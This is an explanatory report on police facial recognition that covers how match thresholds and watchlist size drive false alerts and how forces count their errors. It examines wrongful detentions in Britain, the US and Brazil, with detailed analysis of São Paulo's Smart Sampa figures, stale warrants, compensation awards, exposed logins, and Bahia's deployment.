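# Error rates, accountability and redress in police use of facial recognition

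## How police face searches work and how their errors are counted

Police facial recognition software measures how similar two images of faces are. Officers use it to look for wanted people in a crowd or to identify someone in a recording. In Brazil, Argentina, Britain and the United States, officers have stopped, questioned or jailed people because they trusted a false match, or a correct match to an outdated record.

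Police run these comparisons in two main ways. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, the set of photographs of people police are looking for, and alerts officers while the person is still in view. In a retrospective search, police take a face from a recording or photograph after the event and compare it with a stored database, usually to find a suspect's name. Both use similar software, but a false live alert can lead officers to approach a passer-by within moments, while a false search result can send them to somebody's home with a warrant weeks later.

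### A live alert, step by step

The High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes the system that London's Metropolitan Police uses. Before a deployment, software converts each watchlist photograph into a template, a set of numbers that represents the features of the face. Cameras then film the street, but the software uses only faces in one part of the picture, the zone of recognition, because faces elsewhere are not clear enough. It makes a template of each face in the zone and compares it with each watchlist template, producing a similarity score each time. If a score exceeds a threshold that police chose in advance, the system raises an alert. If no score does, the software deletes the passer-by's template at once, and the face stays blurred on the operator's screen.

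Each manufacturer's face recognition product scores similarity on its own scale, and a score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these products, reports results for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One current product scored the pair at 6803.72 and another at 0.4118, and both scores are strong matches. Two products from 2014 failed to match the same pair. An officer therefore cannot interpret a score without knowing the product and the threshold.

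After an alert, an operator watches the system, and specially trained engagement officers compare the two pictures and decide whether the match is good enough to act on. This step is generally called human review. In the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the glossary that forces in England and Wales share, it is called adjudication, and officers have to allow for things like a head covering, a downward glance or dim light. If they accept the match, one of them approaches the person and tries to establish who they are.

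Even when officers rightly doubt a facial recognition match, this may not help the person they stop. Near London Bridge station in February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that Thompson was the man they wanted. They still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints.

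### A retrospective search, step by step

Police use this kind of search to identify an unknown person from a picture, called the probe image. The Metropolitan Police lists the usual sources of these images as CCTV, mobile phone footage and material from the public. An analyst submits the image, and the software compares its template with those in the database and returns a candidate list of the most similar faces, in order of score. Britain's Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software behind that database in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 candidates, which more than one officer would normally review.

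The analyst may pick one candidate and pass the name to the detective. In the United States, police policy generally treats that name as an investigative lead, which may guide an inquiry but does not by itself justify an arrest. The law requires a level of evidence called probable cause for an arrest, and to get a warrant the detective must satisfy a judge that it exists.

After a face search produces a lead, police often ask a witness to identify the suspect before they seek a warrant. In *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, Wessler (2024) explains how this step can mislead them. He writes for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group that has represented a wrongly arrested man in court and wants police use of the technology banned, but his explanation holds up regardless of that aim. Detectives place the candidate's photograph among five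 "filler" pictures of other people and ask the witness to choose. The software selected the candidate from a huge collection because the face resembles the culprit's, but the fillers were not selected that way. A witness who picks the closest resemblance will therefore tend to pick the candidate, guilty or not. The detective then seems to have two pieces of evidence, a face match and an eyewitness, but both rest on the same resemblance.

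A search that returns the most similar faces is a weaker starting point than it looks, because it returns somebody whether or not the culprit is in the database. Grother's talk includes a search that produces eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. An agency that reviews the top eight candidates would see all of them, while one that reviews only scores above 3.0 would see one, and might see none on another search. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* that investigators generally review a list of top candidates, with a threshold of effectively zero, because staff are there to read it. If the culprit is not in the database, everyone on that list is the wrong person, including the top-ranked candidate.

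A false match affects people whose pictures are in the database, as the National Physical Laboratory points out, and not the person on the recording. Those people may have no connection with the crime or the town, and may never have been near the camera.

### False alerts, missed matches and the threshold

A false alert is a reported match between two different people. A missed match occurs when a person on the watchlist walks through the zone of recognition without triggering an alert, or when a search leaves out a culprit whose photograph is in the database. Testers measure false alerts with the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match above the threshold. In a live system, each passer-by counts as one search.

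Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but increases missed matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measures this trade-off. It used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, during which 401 volunteers, recruited from actors' agencies and the police cadets, each walked past the cameras about ten times among the ordinary crowd. The laboratory ran the video through the software against a watchlist of about 180,000 custody photographs, once with the volunteers' pictures on the list and once without. Any alert for a volunteer in the run without their pictures had to be false.

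| Threshold | Passes by listed people that the system missed | False alerts in the test (watchlist of 180,000) | Expected false alerts per person passing, watchlist of 18,000 | Same, watchlist of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6.2% | 48 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 8.3% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 10.7% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 13.3% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |
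| 63 | 16.9% | 0 | under 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

Some police deployments have used a setting of 55. The figures at that setting are uncertain because the seven false alerts came from only three volunteers, and a different group of 401 people could easily have produced two or fifteen. The clustering also matters because someone who looks like a person on the list may set off the system each time they walk past with that list in use, rather than facing a one-off risk of one in several thousand.

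No threshold is technically correct. Grother says the system's owner sets it to carry out a policy, and police owners have reasons to prefer a loose one. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Police National Database software and found that with no threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. With a threshold strict enough to eliminate false matches in the test, the share of searches that found the right person fell to 91.9%. Wilding and Boffey report that British forces complained that a more accurate version of the system gave them fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use one that misidentified women and Black and Asian people more often than white men. Specialists call such a gap in error rates between groups a demographic differential.

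With good pictures and accurate software, the trade-off between false matches and misses can almost disappear. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a test of a newer British police system, any threshold between 3052 and 3981 gave no errors of either kind. At 2010, 5% of searches for absent people returned somebody. At 7727, the software missed 5% of the people it should have found. But the test pictures were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and most of the subjects faced the camera. Security footage is often far worse, and it can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows a face image of 32 by 24 pixels that scores highly against a different person.

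### More faces and longer lists

Suppose *f* is the chance that a single comparison between two different people scores above the threshold, and the watchlist holds *N* faces. The system compares each passer-by with all *N* faces, so the chance of a false alert for someone not on the list is $1-(1-f)^N$, which is very close to $N \times f$ while that product is small. If *M* such people walk past, the expected number of false alerts is about $M \times N \times f$. Doubling either the crowd or the watchlist therefore roughly doubles the expected number of false alerts, and doubling both roughly quadruples it.

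A tiny error rate per comparison becomes a noticeable one per search when each search involves millions of comparisons. Grother and colleagues give a case in which searching 12 million photographs for 331,201 people who were not among them took almost 4 trillion comparisons. Only about one comparison in 5 billion went wrong, but that still produced 828 false matches, or one for every 400 searches. The wrong people who score highest include twins, siblings and lookalikes. Some apparent errors are correct matches to a person the database lists under two identities, a clerical fault that better software will not fix.

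The National Physical Laboratory calculated the two right-hand columns of the table using the same proportionality, rather than measuring them. If 100,000 people pass a camera at threshold 55, those rates imply about two false alerts with 1,800 faces on the list and about 18 with 18,000. Police who add names "just in case" therefore gain some extra chance of finding a wanted person, but they also stop more people who are not wanted. If the extra names belong to people who are unlikely to be near the camera, the additional stops bring almost no benefit.

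### An invented example

The share of alerts that are correct depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd, which no manufacturer controls. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 people pass the camera, 0.01% of them trigger a false alert, and the system detects 90% of the wanted people who walk by.

| Wanted people who pass | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
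|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |

The 1.8 is an average over many such days. The two rows have the same software, threshold and crowd. An officer who acts on an alert is right nearly two times in three when the crowd contains 20 wanted people, but less than one time in six when it contains two. Sensible officers would doubt the same alert much more on the day with two, but nothing on the screen distinguishes the two days.

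When a force moves its cameras to places where more wanted people walk, or fills its watchlist with people who live nearby, the proportion of false alerts will fall even if the software has not improved.

### What to divide by

Forces, manufacturers and campaigners all publish error rates, and the rates differ enormously because they divide by different things.

The Metropolitan Police reported in April 2026 that more than three million faces had passed its cameras in the previous year, with 12 false alerts, or about one in 250,000. The College of Policing's false alert rate similarly divides false alerts by the number of people who pass through the zone of recognition. This rate measures a passer-by's risk of a false alert on one walk down the street, but not how likely an alert is to be correct. It can also look too low if people are counted more than once, which may happen when a person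 appears on two cameras or is hidden by a bus for a second. The National Physical Laboratory had to merge such duplicates before it calculated its results.

*Alerts.* According to South West Londoner, false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in London in 2020 to 0.56%, or about one in 180, in 2025. The figure of one in 250,000 covers roughly the same year, and both are valid. Dividing by alerts tells an officer how likely an alert is to be wrong, but as the invented example shows, the result depends on who is in the crowd. It also ignores everyone the system missed. A force that sets a very high threshold and raises five alerts in a day, all correct, can claim perfect accuracy even if most of the people on its list walk past undetected.

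Counting the people stopped after false alerts combines the errors of the software with those of the reviewing officers. The count excludes false alerts that officers reject on sight, so a low figure may reflect good software or attentive officers, and a reader cannot tell which. It also omits how long each stop lasted and what the officers demanded.

Police press statements favour counting the people arrested after a false alert. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* covers the year to September 2025, in which the Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests after live deployments, none of them after a false alert. The system falsely flagged ten people, four of whom officers did not stop. A count of arrests leaves out the six they did stop, and also Thompson, who was not arrested either.

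Missed matches hardly appear in these figures, because on an ordinary day nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. To measure the miss rate, a force has to put its own staff on a special watchlist and send them through the crowd. Operational counts of false alerts have a less serious weakness, which is that they depend on human judgement. A laboratory tester knows who everyone is, but on the street an alert counts as false only when a person decides that it is. Under the College of Policing's definitions, an alert that looks right on the screen is a "true alert" before anyone has spoken to the individual, and only a stop can make it a confirmed one.

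### Three different failures

Wrongful detention means holding someone who is not the person police want, or whom they have no valid ground to hold, whether or not a formal arrest follows. Three faults lead to it, and the published error rates measure only one of them.

The software may confuse two people, as it did with Thompson and his brother. Better software, better pictures, a higher threshold and a shorter watchlist all make this less likely.

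The record behind the photograph may be wrong. A warrant is stale when a court has cancelled it but the database still shows it as active. The camera correctly picks out the person named in the warrant, and the officer checks their identity papers, finds that they match, and detains someone who should be free to go. Clerks can also attach the wrong name or photograph to an entry. Changing the match threshold does not prevent these errors, and neither does human review of the two faces, since they are the same face. Such a stop counts as a success in the statistics, because the College of Policing defines a confirmed true alert as one where the person stopped is the person in the watchlist picture, whether or not police had any reason to want them.

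People may also treat a lead as proof. Police in Louisiana used only a Clearview AI search to obtain a warrant for Randal Quran Reid, who lived in Georgia and had never been to Louisiana. He spent nearly a week in jail. Wessler notes that the agency had signed a contract acknowledging that officers must do further research to verify any identity the system produced. The software returned a similar face, as a search is meant to do, and the failure was in how officers used that result. One likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Wessler leaves the cause open, and also lists poor training, pressure to close cases, racism and the unreliability of witnesses as possibilities.

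A false match and a contaminated check can together lead to an arrest. In New Jersey in 2019, a search wrongly suggested Nijeer Parks as a shoplifting suspect. An officer who had seen the real suspect then looked at the result and said it matched his memory, and Parks was arrested.

### Why the case counts are minimums

By April 2024 Wessler could cite at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face search results, and he called them "just the known cases". Most such cases become public because somebody sues or a journalist investigates. A person who spends a night in a cell before the prosecutor drops the charge may never learn that a face search led to the arrest, particularly if the warrant application mentions only the witness who picked the photograph. People who cannot afford a lawyer or have a reason to avoid the police are less likely to complain,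 and someone whom officers stop on the street and release after half an hour may not think a complaint is worth the trouble.

The totals of known wrongful detentions are therefore minimums. Calculating an error rate from them would also require knowing how many searches police ran and how many arrests followed. Comparisons between countries are unreliable too, because more wrongful detentions will come to light in a country with active litigators and an inquisitive press than in one with neither, even if their police make mistakes equally often.

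## São Paulo's Smart Sampa

Lawsuits and reporters bring most wrongful detentions to light, but in São Paulo some of the numbers come from the city government, the Prefeitura de São Paulo. The city runs Smart Sampa, a live facial recognition system that began in 2024 and is Latin America's largest, according to AFP's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026). The city's *Relatório de Transparência* reports results from 21 November 2024 to 21 May 2025, and its *Segundo Relatório de Transparência* covers the next six months.

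Three public authorities are involved in each stop. The city connects the cameras, and its municipal guard, the Guarda Civil Metropolitana, monitors the alerts and makes the stops. The state of São Paulo supplies the photographs of wanted people, and its Civil Police run the police stations. Courts across Brazil enter arrest warrants in a national database, the BNMP, which the National Council of Justice manages. Both the city and the state have pointed to that database when detentions turned out to be wrongful.

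The network grew from 21,310 cameras in November 2024 to 40,000 by September 2025. Half of the 40,000 belonged to companies, shops, apartment blocks and private homes that had agreed to join. The city also put 100 cameras on police and guard motorcycles and began to connect its buses to the network.

### From alert to police station

When the software raises an alert, a guard officer in the monitoring centre checks whether the warrant is active in the national database, compares the two faces and looks at the video around the alert. If satisfied, the officer tells a supervisor, sends the nearest patrol and follows the person from camera to camera until the patrol arrives.

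The guards look at the person and ask for identification. They take the person to a police station if they believe the match is right or if they cannot establish who the person is, so many of the doubtful cases also go to the station. The city's examples include cases where the person has no identity document or only an uncertified photocopy, where the watchlist photograph is poor, and where the wanted person is a twin or sibling of the person stopped. At the station, the Civil Police consult official records, take fingerprints if they need to, and read the court file.

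Item 15 of the guard's written procedure specifies which databases the operator must consult and whom to inform. It requires the operator to "confirm" the alert, with reference to a figure, but sets no criteria for comparing the faces and does not require another officer to compare them independently. The procedure forbids operators to send patrols out needlessly, but the first expected result it lists is dispatch in the shortest possible time.

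Guard officials approved this procedure on 20 May 2025. It tells operators to act on alerts of 90% similarity or more, and lists inattention to that exact percentage as a possible operator error. But the Prefeitura de São Paulo annexed the procedure to a report in which the city says it had already raised the threshold to 92% in early February of that year. The procedure sets the threshold for missing people at 80%, while the body of the report gives it as 90%.

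The gap between 90% and 92% may have had no practical effect, because operators see only the alerts that the software raises. But it matters to anyone who wants to hold the guard to its own rules, such as a lawyer for someone the system flagged at 91%. Neither percentage is the probability that the two faces belong to the same person.

### A year of results

| | 21 Nov 2024 to 21 May 2025 | 22 May to 22 Nov 2025 |
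|---|---|---|
| Faces on the watchlist | about 80,000 | about 172,000 |
| People stopped | 1,246 | 1,334 |
| Formally arrested | 1,153 | 1,198 |
| Released on the spot | 11 | 7 |
| Taken to a station, then released | 82 (6.6% of stops) | 129 (9.7%) |
| of these, stale warrant | 53 (4.3%) | 88 (6.6%) |
| of these, error in the record | 6 (0.5%) | 5 (0.4%) |
| of these, face error | 23 (1.8%) | 36 (2.7%) |

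Over the year, the police released 211 people whom guards had taken to a station, about one in twelve of those the guards stopped. Record errors are faults in the database entry, such as photographs of two different people or a warrant with the wrong name.

The rise in face errors from 1.8% to 2.7% of stops could be chance. If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap at least this wide would still occur about 15% of the time (p ≈ 0.15). The rise in stale warrants is harder to attribute to chance, since a gap at least that wide would occur only about 1% of the time.

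The count of face errors may also be too low, because some of the 18 people whom guards released on the spot had shown a photo document proving they were not the person sought. The city does not say how many. If all 18 were face errors, the total for the year would be 77 instead of 59. Even then, the guards would have caught fewer than one in four of these errors on the street. The categories in the table add up exactly to the number of people stopped, so the table does not include anyone whom guards looked at and let go without asking for papers. Either this never happened, although the written procedure provides for it, or the city does not count it as a stop.

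These are all shares of stops. Neither report gives the number of faces the cameras scanned, so nobody can calculate the false positive identification rate or a passer-by's risk of a false alert. The reports also omit the total number of alerts, so nobody can calculate what share were wrong or how many the operators rejected. The number rejected would be the best available measure of whether human review has any effect. The city should have this number, because the procedure requires operators to log every alert they close. The reports contain no test of how many wanted people the system misses.

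### The higher threshold and the longer list

The city credits the 92% threshold with cutting face errors from 17 to 6. The 17 occurred in the roughly 72 days before the change and the 6 in the 110 days after it, and together they make up all 23 face errors in the first half-year. If errors had occurred at a steady rate, a split this lopsided would happen about once in a thousand times, so the fall was probably real.

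It is less clear whether the threshold caused this. In the same half-year, the city stopped checking alerts against any database except the national warrant database and introduced sample checks of its own procedures. Operators were also gaining experience. A drop in the number of stops after January may also have contributed, but the reports do not give monthly figures for stops.

The improvement did not last. The threshold stayed at 92% throughout the second half-year, but there were 36 face errors, or one every five days. The rate had been one every four days before the change and one every 18 days just after it.

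São Paulo's city government attributes the increase in errors to the additional cameras and to the watchlist, which had grown from about 80,000 faces to 172,000. Expected false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the list if the crowd and the threshold stay the same. At the earlier rate of six errors in 110 days, there would have been about ten in the 185 days of the second period, and a list 2.15 times as long would raise that to about 22. The actual number was 36. If the extra cameras had also nearly doubled the number of faces scanned, the estimate would be about 41. But an estimate based on six cases is very loose, and the 22 could be as low as 8 or as high as 47. The figures are consistent with the city's explanation, but also with several others.

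The authorities chose to more than double the list without raising the threshold again. The guard then made 45 more arrests than in the first half-year, an increase of 4%, and took 47 more people to a station only for the police to release them. Arrests per thousand faces on the list fell from about 14 to about seven. This comparison may slightly understate the expansion's effect, because by then the guard had already caught many of the easier fugitives and arrests might otherwise have dropped.

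### "Nobody arrested"

In both reports, the city states that no one was arrested because of an inconsistency in facial recognition. The city uses *presa* (arrested) only for people whom police formally arrest at the station, and calls those whom guards bring in *conduzidas* (taken). By that definition, the claim is consistent with the table, since police released all 59 people in the face error row.

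Armed guards stopped these people in public, put them in a vehicle and held them until the Civil Police established who they were. This is wrongful detention even without a formal arrest, and AFP describes them as detainees whom the system had mistaken for others.

In one known case, which AFP dates to December 2025, the system mistook a retired man of 80 for a rapist, and officers held him for hours. If the officers followed the procedure, an operator compared his face with the wanted man's and guards looked at him in person before he reached the station. AFP does not explain how the match got past both checks. The table does not include his case because the second reporting period ended on 22 November.

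The statement is also weak because the city counts an error only if the police at the station notice it. If they failed to clear a misidentified person, that person would be counted among the 1,153 or the 1,198 formal arrests, even if a judge ordered their release the next day, because the reports cover only releases by the police. The zero therefore results from how the city defines the categories, and it cannot show that the station check never fails.

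### Whose colour the reports record

Brazilian official statistics use the categories white, brown (*parda*), black, yellow and indigenous. Of the 36 people in the second period's face error row, the city lists four as white, four as brown and one as black, and leaves the colour blank for the other 27. In the first period, it gives a colour for 14 of 23 people.

The city explains that the colour is the one declared in the warrant, and that a blank means the warrant did not include it. When the guard detains someone on a stale warrant, the entry still describes the person detained. In a face error, the warrant is for someone else, so the nine recorded entries describe the fugitives, and the reports contain no information about the colour of anyone the guard detained because of a false match.

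Orlando Morando, the city's security secretary, told AFP that the system "has no prejudice", and the city blames the justice system for the missing data. This explanation is reasonable for arrests, where colour is missing for about half of the people in the second period. It does not explain the missing data for face errors, because the warrant was for someone else and could not have contained the misidentified person's colour. Officers formally identify these people at the station before releasing them, and could record their colour then.

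Amarilis Costa, who directs the lawyers' network Liberdade, told AFP that the gap makes it impossible to know whether the system discriminates by race. Complete records for the 59 would show whether black and brown residents make up a larger share of the wrongly detained than of the city's population. They would not fully settle whether the system discriminates, because calculating a demographic differential also requires the number of people in each group who walked past the cameras.

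The tables by sex have no missing entries. Women account for seven of the 59 face errors (12%) and 145 of the 2,351 arrests (6%). Seven errors are too few to support a conclusion. The system also takes sex from the warrant, so these entries may describe the wanted person rather than the person misidentified.

### Stale warrants

Of the 211 people whom police released at the station, 141 (two-thirds) had been correctly identified by the cameras but had a warrant that was no longer valid. A judge had ordered their release, cancelled the warrant or acquitted them, or they had received a pardon, and nobody had updated the national database.

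In November 2025, armed police burst into a mental health centre where a group of psychiatric patients were in therapy and handcuffed one of them, according to AFP. The police released him after hours at the station, and the authorities said his warrant was no longer valid. Smart Sampa uses images from cameras in health centres as well as on the street.

The operator's check before dispatch cannot prevent this kind of detention, because the operator looks up the warrant in the national database, which contains the mistake. Since the change in the first half-year, the guard no longer consults other systems at this stage. That avoids contradictions between sources, but it also removes the chance that another source would show the warrant had lapsed. The police at the station find the mistake by reading the court file, which under the procedure nobody opens until the person is in custody.

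The city correctly argues that it has no control over what courts put into the database. It also says the police need to take the person to the station so that they can ask for the entry to be corrected. In effect, people whom a court has already cleared spend hours in custody so that the authorities can fix their own records.

The database can also list the wrong person. Correio Braziliense (2025) describes the arrest of a young man over unpaid child support, on a warrant from the state of Minas Gerais. His lawyer said he had never been there and was 12 when the case began in 2017. Any judge in the country can enter an order in the database, and police in any state can carry it out. The article does not indicate that a camera was involved, but a camera network makes such an error more dangerous because it searches for everyone on the list continuously.

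Child support accounts for 71 of the 141 stale warrants and seems to account for a similar share of arrests. Almost half of the arrests are categorized as "other", and according to a study that Costa co-wrote, nearly all of those people owed child support, which is a civil matter. Child support warrants therefore do not seem to go stale much more often than criminal ones. Costa objects that the city presents Smart Sampa as an answer to crime but uses it for "civil control".

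### Five thousand reais

One man in São Paulo has won compensation over a mistaken arrest. The news site Núcleo Jornalismo reported his case, and the columnist Miguel (2026) retells it in *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros*. Guards arrested the man at a public health clinic, handcuffed him and put him in a patrol car, and the city celebrated the arrest in a video on its YouTube channel. The next day, at a hearing to review the arrest, a judge saw the mistake. The 2018 warrant still showed as active, although the man was already serving his sentence under the open regime, which lets a convicted person live and work outside prison.

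He was applying for a job as a driver at the time, and colleagues watched the video. Miguel writes that the arrest harmed his mental health and his working life.

The state attorney's office blamed the out-of-date national database and argued that the officers had only done their duty by responding to the alert. The São Paulo Court of Justice held the state liable and awarded him R$5,000, roughly US$1,000. In Miguel's account, the court considered the exposure on YouTube serious and played down the loss of liberty. Miguel mentions no order against the city, although the guard, the alert system and the YouTube channel all belong to it.

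His case also contradicts one of the city's main defences. Morando told AFP that "no one remained imprisoned by mistake" because the police had released the people concerned. This man stayed in custody until the following day, and a judge, not the police, found the error. Miguel includes him among the stale-warrant releases in the city's figures. Under the city's definitions, however, anyone brought before a judge has been formally arrested, so he would count as one of the system's successes.

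The São Paulo award is small compared with other Brazilian awards for mistaken arrest. A man in Mato Grosso received R$35,000 for three days in jail after police confused him with a fugitive murderer, according to Só Notícias' *Justiça condena Estado a indenizar homem preso por engano em Sinop* (2026). Another man received R$30,000 for 12 days, according to Bahia Notícias' *Pernambuco é condenado a indenizar em R$ 30 mil homem preso*. Neither article mentions facial recognition. The awards come to about R$11,700 per day in Mato Grosso, R$2,500 in Pernambuco and R$5,000 in São Paulo, so the courts have no obvious standard rate. The São Paulo award is not the lowest per day, but it had to cover a public humiliation as well as a night in custody.

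Awards of this size put little pressure on the authorities. If all 211 people had won R$5,000 each, the total would have been about R$1.06 million. The city pays the consortium that operates Smart Sampa R$11.1 million a month, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Smart Sampa reclama de onda de violência inesperada para pedir reajuste* (2026).

### The city's case for the system

The city defends Smart Sampa by pointing to its results. *Prefeitura de SP investiga vazamento de câmeras do Smart Sampa* (Grandi, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the system had led to the capture of 3,628 fugitives and helped find 284 missing people. A digital "prisonometer" outside the monitoring centre displays a running total of people jailed, and Miguel points out that it never shows the errors. Morando told AFP that the captured fugitives would fill seven prisons and that he could no longer imagine the city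 without the system.

The formal arrests in the year covered by the two reports include people wanted for robbery, drug trafficking, rape and homicide, some of whom would probably still be free without the cameras. A fair judgement has to weigh these arrests against the 211 people whom police took in and released. The reports allow that comparison, but they do not include an estimate of how many of the fugitives police would have found by ordinary means.

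The city says that robberies fell by nearly 15% in 2025, but a fall in one city in one year does not show that the cameras caused it. Robbery rates also move with the economy, policing tactics and the resale market for stolen phones. A better test would compare districts that received cameras early with similar districts that received them later, before and after installation. Such a test would have been possible because the city expanded the network in stages, from 21,310 cameras to 40,000.

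In October 2026 the operator asked for a higher fee, citing an unexpected wave of violence, according to Jornal de Brasília, and the city granted another R$338,700 a month. It is awkward for the city to advertise falling crime while paying more to an operator that complains of rising violence, though the complaint does not strictly contradict the claimed fall in robberies, which concerns the previous year.

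### The exposed logins

On 20 October 2026 the news site UOL revealed that 181 usernames and passwords for Smart Sampa had been in a public online repository for about 11 months. *Conselho Nacional de Direitos Humanos pede suspensão do Smart Sampa* (Crobelatti, 2026) reports that the repository also held personal details of more than 6,000 security officers and instructions for replicating the platform's interface. Anyone who found the repository could view more than 58,000 cameras, including those in nurseries, schools and hospitals, look up people and vehicles, and insert data into the system.

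For people the system wrongly flags, the most serious consequence of the exposure is doubt about the records of who checked each alert. The city promises in its second report that a human validates every incident and that each stage is traceable. To trace a wrongful stop, an investigator has to know which officer accepted the alert. The National Human Rights Council, a federal body, argues that the platform's predictable, shared passwords make it impossible to attribute actions to individual users. The exposure began around November 2025, as the second reporting period was ending, so it gives little reason to doubt the published counts. But if officers were already sharing logins, the uncertainty over who made each check goes back further.

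The city denied any technical failure. It blamed and suspended one authorised employee, out of more than 7,500 people with access, and introduced individual passwords and two-step login. In Crítica's *Nunes diz que vazamento no Smart Sampa foi por falha humana* (2026), Mayor Ricardo Nunes says users will also have to pass a facial recognition check, and the administration says it is too early to know whether outsiders viewed any images. Grandi notes that the city's audit court oversees the programme and that the city says it carries out regular audits and security tests. Neither the court's oversight nor the city's audits and tests caught the leak in 11 months. The council cites the leak's discovery by journalists as evidence that the supervision its rules require was missing.

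The council called for the system's suspension, the preservation of its records and compensation for collective harm. It has no power to suspend the system itself, so it sent the request to São Paulo's public prosecutors and recommended that they sue the city. The operator may also be liable, since its R$588 million contract provides for fines and other sanctions if it fails to meet its obligations, according to *Falhas no Smart Sampa expõem Sentinelx e contrato de R$ 588 milhões* (Machado da Costa, 2026).

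A second breach soon left 17,000 cameras belonging to partner companies open for five days without a password, according to Antonelli (2026) in *Segunda brecha em um mês expõe 17 mil câmeras no Smart Sampa*. This breach is harder to blame on one employee who leaked credentials. The city opened an investigation on 3 November, according to Alves (2026) in *Prefeitura de SP abre investigação sobre vazamento de dados sigilosos*. Ten days later, Jornal de Brasília reported a police inquiry in *Polícia de SP abre inquérito para investigar falhas no Smart Sampa* (2026).

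The cameras are still in use. Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Prefeitura inaugura Central de Inteligência da cidade* announces the monitoring centre's move to the city's historic post office building. The city also still publicises individual arrests. Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Procurado pela Justiça por tráfico de drogas é preso* reports that officers stopped a man while he was seeking medical care.

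## Bahia, Rio de Janeiro and Sergipe

São Paulo's city government publishes a count of its errors, which few other Brazilian authorities do. CESeC, a security research centre at Candido Mendes University in Rio de Janeiro, and Lapin, a technology policy laboratory, examined what 50 facial recognition projects published and how they answered requests for information. Biometric Update's *Brazilian groups call for ban on facial recognition* reports that about 80% of the agencies gave no figure for arrests made with the technology, and that about 80% of the projects had no impact report. Most agencies provided no information on false positives, and some said it was confidential. The researchers could not tell whether the missing error figures existed.

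### Bahia

The north-eastern state of Bahia has used live facial recognition since 2019, longer than any other state. The military police, who patrol the streets in Brazilian states, arrested 19-year-old Marcos Vinicius de Jesus Neri on 5 March that year, during Carnival in the capital, Salvador. The news site Brasil de Fato describes this as the country's first arrest made using the technology. Two months later the governor, Rui Costa, said at an event in China that he was "very happy with the initial result".

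The state's security secretary, Maurício Barbosa, presented a fuller account of that result to the federal Chamber of Deputies in April 2019. The slides, from the state's public security department (SSP-BA, 2019), list 152 alerts during Carnival, 32 people whom police stopped and took in, and one arrest, on a homicide warrant. They do not record what happened to the other 31 people. If police released them, as the slides imply, the system led officers to detain 31 people without grounds to catch one.

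Arrests in Bahia have since grown quickly. Tajra (2024), in *Ainda sem regulação, estados prendem centenas de pessoas utilizando reconhecimento facial*, counted 1,547 by May 2024, about 90% of the arrests that four states reported to the legal magazine Consultor Jurídico. The total had reached 2,397 by the first days of 2025, according to Jornal do Sudoeste's *Reconhecimento Facial alcança 12 foragidos nas primeiras 48h de 2025* (2025). Police made 1,131 of those arrests in 2024, almost as many as in the previous five years combined.

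Jornal da Chapada's *Bahia carnaval termina sem morte violenta com 36 presos pelo reconhecimento facial* (2024) reports that the system led to 36 arrests across the state during the 2024 Carnival. Of these, 34 were in Salvador, where gates with facial recognition counted about 11 million entries, or roughly one arrest per 300,000 entries. At the false alert rate London's police reported in 2026, 11 million entries would produce about 44 false alerts, more than the number of arrests, though Bahia's own rate is unknown. The state deployed 1,346 facial recognition cameras for Carnival 2026, according to SSP-BA's *Esquema de Segurança Carnaval 2026* (2026).

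The CESeC and Lapin study counted 1,750 arrests in Bahia over six years. More than half were for matters the researchers class as minor, such as theft and unpaid child support. The first 48 hours of 2025 fit this pattern. Police caught 12 people, four of whom owed child support, and the rest included men wanted for homicide and robbery. The state did not introduce the cameras to collect debts, though a parent who is owed child support may not consider the matter minor.

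*Surveillance Algorithms*, an article on police cameras in Brazil, puts the Bahia contract that includes facial recognition at US$126.35 million up to July 2026, covering 78 of the state's 417 municipalities. The anti-corruption group Transparência Brasil, in *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025), puts the cost at R$600 million since 2019. It cites an estimate by O Panóptico, the CESeC project that monitors the technology, that the money could have paid for 1,500 ambulances.

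Dividing R$600 million by 2,397 arrests gives about R$250,000 per arrest. That is probably too high, because the arrest total stops in January 2025 and the contract also pays for equipment with other uses. If police had made as many arrests in 2025 as in 2024, the figure would fall to about R$170,000. Neither figure accounts for fugitives whom police would have caught without facial recognition.

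The department, SSP-BA, argues in its *Relatório de Gestão da SSP 2023* (2025) that the technology makes better use of limited staff. Thallita Lima, who coordinates research at O Panóptico, replies in *Surveillance Algorithms* that crime rates in Bahia have not improved and that killings by police have risen. But statewide trends like these, or like São Paulo's fall in robberies, do not show what effect the cameras had.

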